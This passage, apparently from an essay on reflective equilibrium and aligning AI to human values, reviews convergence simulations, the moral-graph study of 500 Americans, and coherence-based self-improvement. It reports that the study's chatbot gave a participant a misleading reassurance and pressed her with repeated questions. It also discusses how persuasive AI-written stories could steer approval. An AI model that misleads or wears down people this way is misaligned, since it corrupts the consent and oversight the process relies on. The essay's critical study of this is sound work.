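If the draw goes the other way, she ends up believing that she should always do the most good, again with a score of 0.992. Her views are more coherent in both cases, but whether she would stop at a road accident depends on one random draw. The weights matter too. If faithfulness counted for 0.15 and systematicity for 0.50, she would keep her view on the coat even though her theory doesn't explain it.

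### Reasoners who never meet

Later simulations used this model to test whether people with different starting points end up closer together. The computer generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences with no real content, and for each set it gave two reasoners random starting commitments. The two reasoners never saw each other's views. The analysis included only those who reached a full equilibrium, about half of the 26,000. In a full equilibrium, the score is the highest possible and the theory implies all of the commitments and nothing else.

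The simulations measured agreement by compatibility and similarity. Two sets of views are compatible if one person could hold all of them without contradiction, given the arguments. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and a sentence that one reasoner accepts and the other rejects lowers it twice as much as a sentence on which only one of them has a view. The middle row of this table has the main results, and the other rows have the results under different weights.

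| Weight on systematicity | Compatible pairs, before and after | Average similarity, before and after | Pairs that ended in the same place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 13% → 23% | 0.54 → 0.55 | 15% |
| 0.35 | 7% → 31% | 0.46 → 0.57 | 27% |
| 0.55 | 18% → 57% | 0.59 → 0.67 | 34% |

(The starting figures differ because the weights affect which reasoners reach a full equilibrium.)

So reflection brought the reasoners somewhat closer together but usually not to the same view. The last column covers only pairs in which each reasoner had one possible destination. With the middle weights, nearly a quarter of the reasoners who reached a full equilibrium had more than one possible destination, because of ties like Ruth's. Of the pairs that began with compatible views, 17% ended with incompatible ones.

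A further test used every possible starting position for each of 30 sets of arguments. In a typical set, about 870 starting positions led to a full equilibrium, but they led to only 22 different ones. So the method doesn't let people justify anything they happened to believe at the start. But in all 30 sets, each of the seven sentences was true in at least one equilibrium and false in another.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter, in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They guaranteed that each reasoner would reach an equilibrium and constrained how they deliberated, but still found it surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* tested four variants of a formal model, including the original, and found that their behaviour depended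 crucially on the details.

### Where the extra agreement comes from

The reasoners had no contact and saw no summary, so neither social pressure nor a displayed median can explain any of this agreement. But other features of the model could produce it.

Part of the rise in compatibility comes from people removing contradictions from their own views. If one person's commitments contradict each other, they can't be compatible with anyone else's. Random starting commitments often contain such contradictions, but commitments in a full equilibrium never do. Some pairs therefore became compatible only because one or both members had resolved a contradiction of their own, which is a real improvement but a modest kind of agreement.

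The reasoners in each pair also used the same list of sentences, accepted the same arguments and gave the three measures the same weights. Real people dispute all of these. Two people who disagree about abortion may also disagree about which arguments are valid, and reflection could then increase their disagreement.

The preference for simple theories probably matters most. Only a few possible theories have few principles and many implications, so people who look for such theories will often choose the same ones. In the table, agreement after reflection rises with the weight on systematicity, although the other weights changed as well and may account for some of the rise. Whether the agreement is real, in the sense of resting on relevant reasons, depends on whether simplicity is a reason to believe a moral theory. Physicists can point to simple theories that made successful predictions, but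 moral philosophers have no similar record, and Ruth's simple theory implied that she should drive past an accident.

Whoever writes the list of sentences also has a lot of influence. Suppose the list leaves out "Always do the most good" and Ruth starts with the same five judgments. The tie disappears, and she always ends up with "Always keep promises", as would everybody else who shared her judgments and weights. They would all agree because the list left out a principle, even though each of them had reasoned alone and honestly. An organiser could test for this by giving similar groups different lists of principles, much as a false-feedback experiment gives groups different medians.

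People may not need to reach the same equilibrium. Lohse (2024) explains in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies* that Rawls hoped citizens with different moral doctrines could each justify a shared political conception of justice in their own way. Ruth's two possible selves disagree about promises in general, but both would visit the lonely father.

### Five hundred Americans and a moral graph

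Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, studied moral learning in real people. They recruited 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation, to help decide how ChatGPT should respond to a difficult message. Each participant chose one of three messages: a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent asking how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. Participants took a median of 15 minutes to complete the process.

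First, a chatbot running on GPT-4 interviewed each person about what they pay attention to when making choices like these. Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria that people use to make choices and care about for more than practical reasons. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion expresses a value. The chatbot summarised each person's criteria on a "values card", and 97% of participants ended up with one. Software then merged cards that seemed to express the same value, leaving 85.

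GPT-4 next wrote short stories in which a character moves from one of these values to another. Participants each read three stories, chosen because they were close to their own concerns, and said whether the character had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one, labelled with the situation it applied to. The resulting "moral graph" had 100 arrows.

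Klingefjord and colleagues chose the winning values for each situation using PageRank, a method invented for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other values, especially high-scoring ones. If people judge that A is wiser than B, and others judge that D is wiser than A, then the first judgment also raises D's score. The method is meant to find the values that people arrive at after learning something, rather than the most popular values, which a simple vote would pick.

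In the follow-up survey, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and the process scored higher on every relevant question than Polis did with two similar samples of 300 people. There was also some sign that relevant experience carried extra weight. "Informed Autonomy", the value most often expressed by people who said they had had or considered an abortion, rose in the PageRank ranking as more arrows came in, but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. This is only one value, though, and it came up in 22% of 60 conversations, or about 13.

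Another headline figure is harder to interpret because the paper describes it in two ways. In one place, Klingefjord and colleagues report that they showed people their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs had ended up in a fair position. Elsewhere, the 89% are people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. Only the second result would show that people had come to agree, since someone can accept their value's position as fair and still think it is wiser than the winning one.

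### An interview about abortion

Klingefjord and colleagues used software to rate how ideological participants' answers on abortion were, and printed the interview that began with the highest-rated answer. The participant wrote that the girl shouldn't have an abortion because it would be murder. When the chatbot asked for personal stories, the participant said she had once thought she was pregnant at college and would have chosen an abortion then, but had stopped being pro-choice as her faith matured. The chatbot replied that she seemed to value maturation and reflection. It eventually offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", which states that ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs and does not mention abortion.

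She accepted it only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot told her that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users" and asked whether she was satisfied. She said no. It then asked her to consider only her own interactions with ChatGPT, and she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value, but the transcript shows no change to the card.

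The reassurance was misleading because the exercise was meant to build a shared target for training AI models. The repeated question also resembles the extra Delphi rounds that Sackman thought wore down people who disagreed. The participant held out better than most might, but the card still left out both her original judgment and her condition.

The chatbot was clumsy, but the method also contributed to the problem. Klingefjord and colleagues say that conflicts between values are often illusory because one side has offered a slogan instead of a value. By their definition, "abortion is murder" is a slogan, so neither it nor the disagreement about it can appear in the graph. The winning value in this participant's part of the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasises a person's own relationship with their faith and conscience. Many people on both sides of the abortion debate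 could accept that as a way for a chatbot to talk to a frightened girl. That agreement would be useful, and it is mostly what the researchers were asking about, but people could agree on how to give advice without moving any closer on abortion.

Participants were about as likely to choose a card written for a different message (38.3% of the time) as one written for their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues see this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations. It could also mean that many cards are general enough to suit almost any conversation, although the software had selected cards relevant to each person's concerns.

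### Stories with a built-in direction

In one of the stories, the narrator thought discipline was the key to success but felt exhausted and uninspired. After a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy research, the narrator realised that curiosity works better. GPT-4 prepared this story by working out what both values were "really about" and what the change had clarified. Klingefjord and colleagues had it present each change as a gain in wisdom so that people would judge whether it was one, not just say which value they preferred.

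The opposite story would be easy to write. Someone follows every new interest, leaves projects unfinished, and learns from a patient piano teacher that discipline makes curiosity worth having. The researchers don't report testing any story in reverse, but they could show each version to a random half of the participants. If majorities approved of both changes, the direction they favored would depend on which story they had read. Without this equivalent of a false-feedback test, we can't tell how much of the agreement was about wisdom and how much was a response to a well-told story.

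The graph contained only one small cycle, in which following the arrows leads back to the starting value. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign of coherence, but it is weak evidence. If GPT-4 had a consistent idea of which values are wiser, participants who approved of every story would also have produced a graph without cycles. The arrows also connect at most 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs among the 85 values, so contradictions had few chances to appear.

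The choice of stories can also determine which value wins. Suppose there are three values, A, B and C, and participants approve of every story they see. With PageRank's usual settings, the scores are:

| Stories shown | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A to B | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| From A to B, and from B to C | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| From A to B, and from C to B | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.21 |

C wins only if GPT-4 writes a story that leads to it. Real participants could reject stories, and they did when they saw no gain in moving between curiosity and a healthy family environment in either direction. But they could judge only the changes they were shown. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model could bias the stories, and suggest using real people's accounts of how their values changed.

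They also hope that a superintelligent AI could one day add its own values and arrows for people to check. This has an advantage over coherent extrapolated volition, because people would approve each step themselves instead of relying on a simulation of their approval. But an AI that is better at finding wiser values would probably also be better at writing convincing stories, so people's approval would become a weaker check as the AI improved.

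### Later work on guided reflection

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) presents the moral graph as a model for other work and leaves open how to distinguish genuine moral assistance from subtle manipulation. It also criticises methods that collect values as free text, because a satisfied user may have just accepted what the AI suggested. The same objection applies to a chatbot that writes someone's values card and asks whether they like it.

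*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) likewise uses a language model to lead people through reflective dialogues about how an AI should behave. It builds on research suggesting that people often don't have ready-made preferences in new situations and form them by reflecting. If so, an interviewer helps create the preferences it records, and a different interviewer might record different ones. Researchers could check this by having two chatbots built by different companies interview people from the same population.

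Other work applies reflective equilibrium to the models themselves. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares the text a model first learns from to a person's initial judgments, human feedback to more considered judgments, and the model's resulting behaviour to moral principles. The analogy is suggestive, but it doesn't show that models trained from different starting points would reach similar principles.

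Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, tested a related process on questions with known answers. They define the coherence of a set of answers by how well a language model can predict each answer from the ones before it:

$$\text{coherence} = \log_2 P(a_1) + \log_2 P(a_2 \mid a_1) + \log_2 P(a_3 \mid a_1, a_2) + \dots$$

A small Llama model answered 100 school mathematics questions. Over 40 rounds, it then answered some of them again, using its other answers as examples without being told which were correct. Its accuracy, averaged over 100 runs, rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. It had peaked at 45.9% on average, so later rounds undid about half of the gain. The researchers could identify the peak only because they had the correct answers.

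In early trials, some runs collapsed into answers that were coherent but poor. This happened less often when Qiu and colleagues drew new answers from an equal mixture of two predictions, one based on the current answers and one on the starting context. The mixture works a little like faithfulness in Beisbart's model, since it keeps the process from drifting too far from where it began.

Their theory suggests that making answers more coherent improves accuracy when training has already given the model a good approximation of the truth. That is a reasonable assumption for school mathematics. But a model learns about moral questions from what people have written, including their shared mistakes, and more coherence could make those mistakes more consistent.
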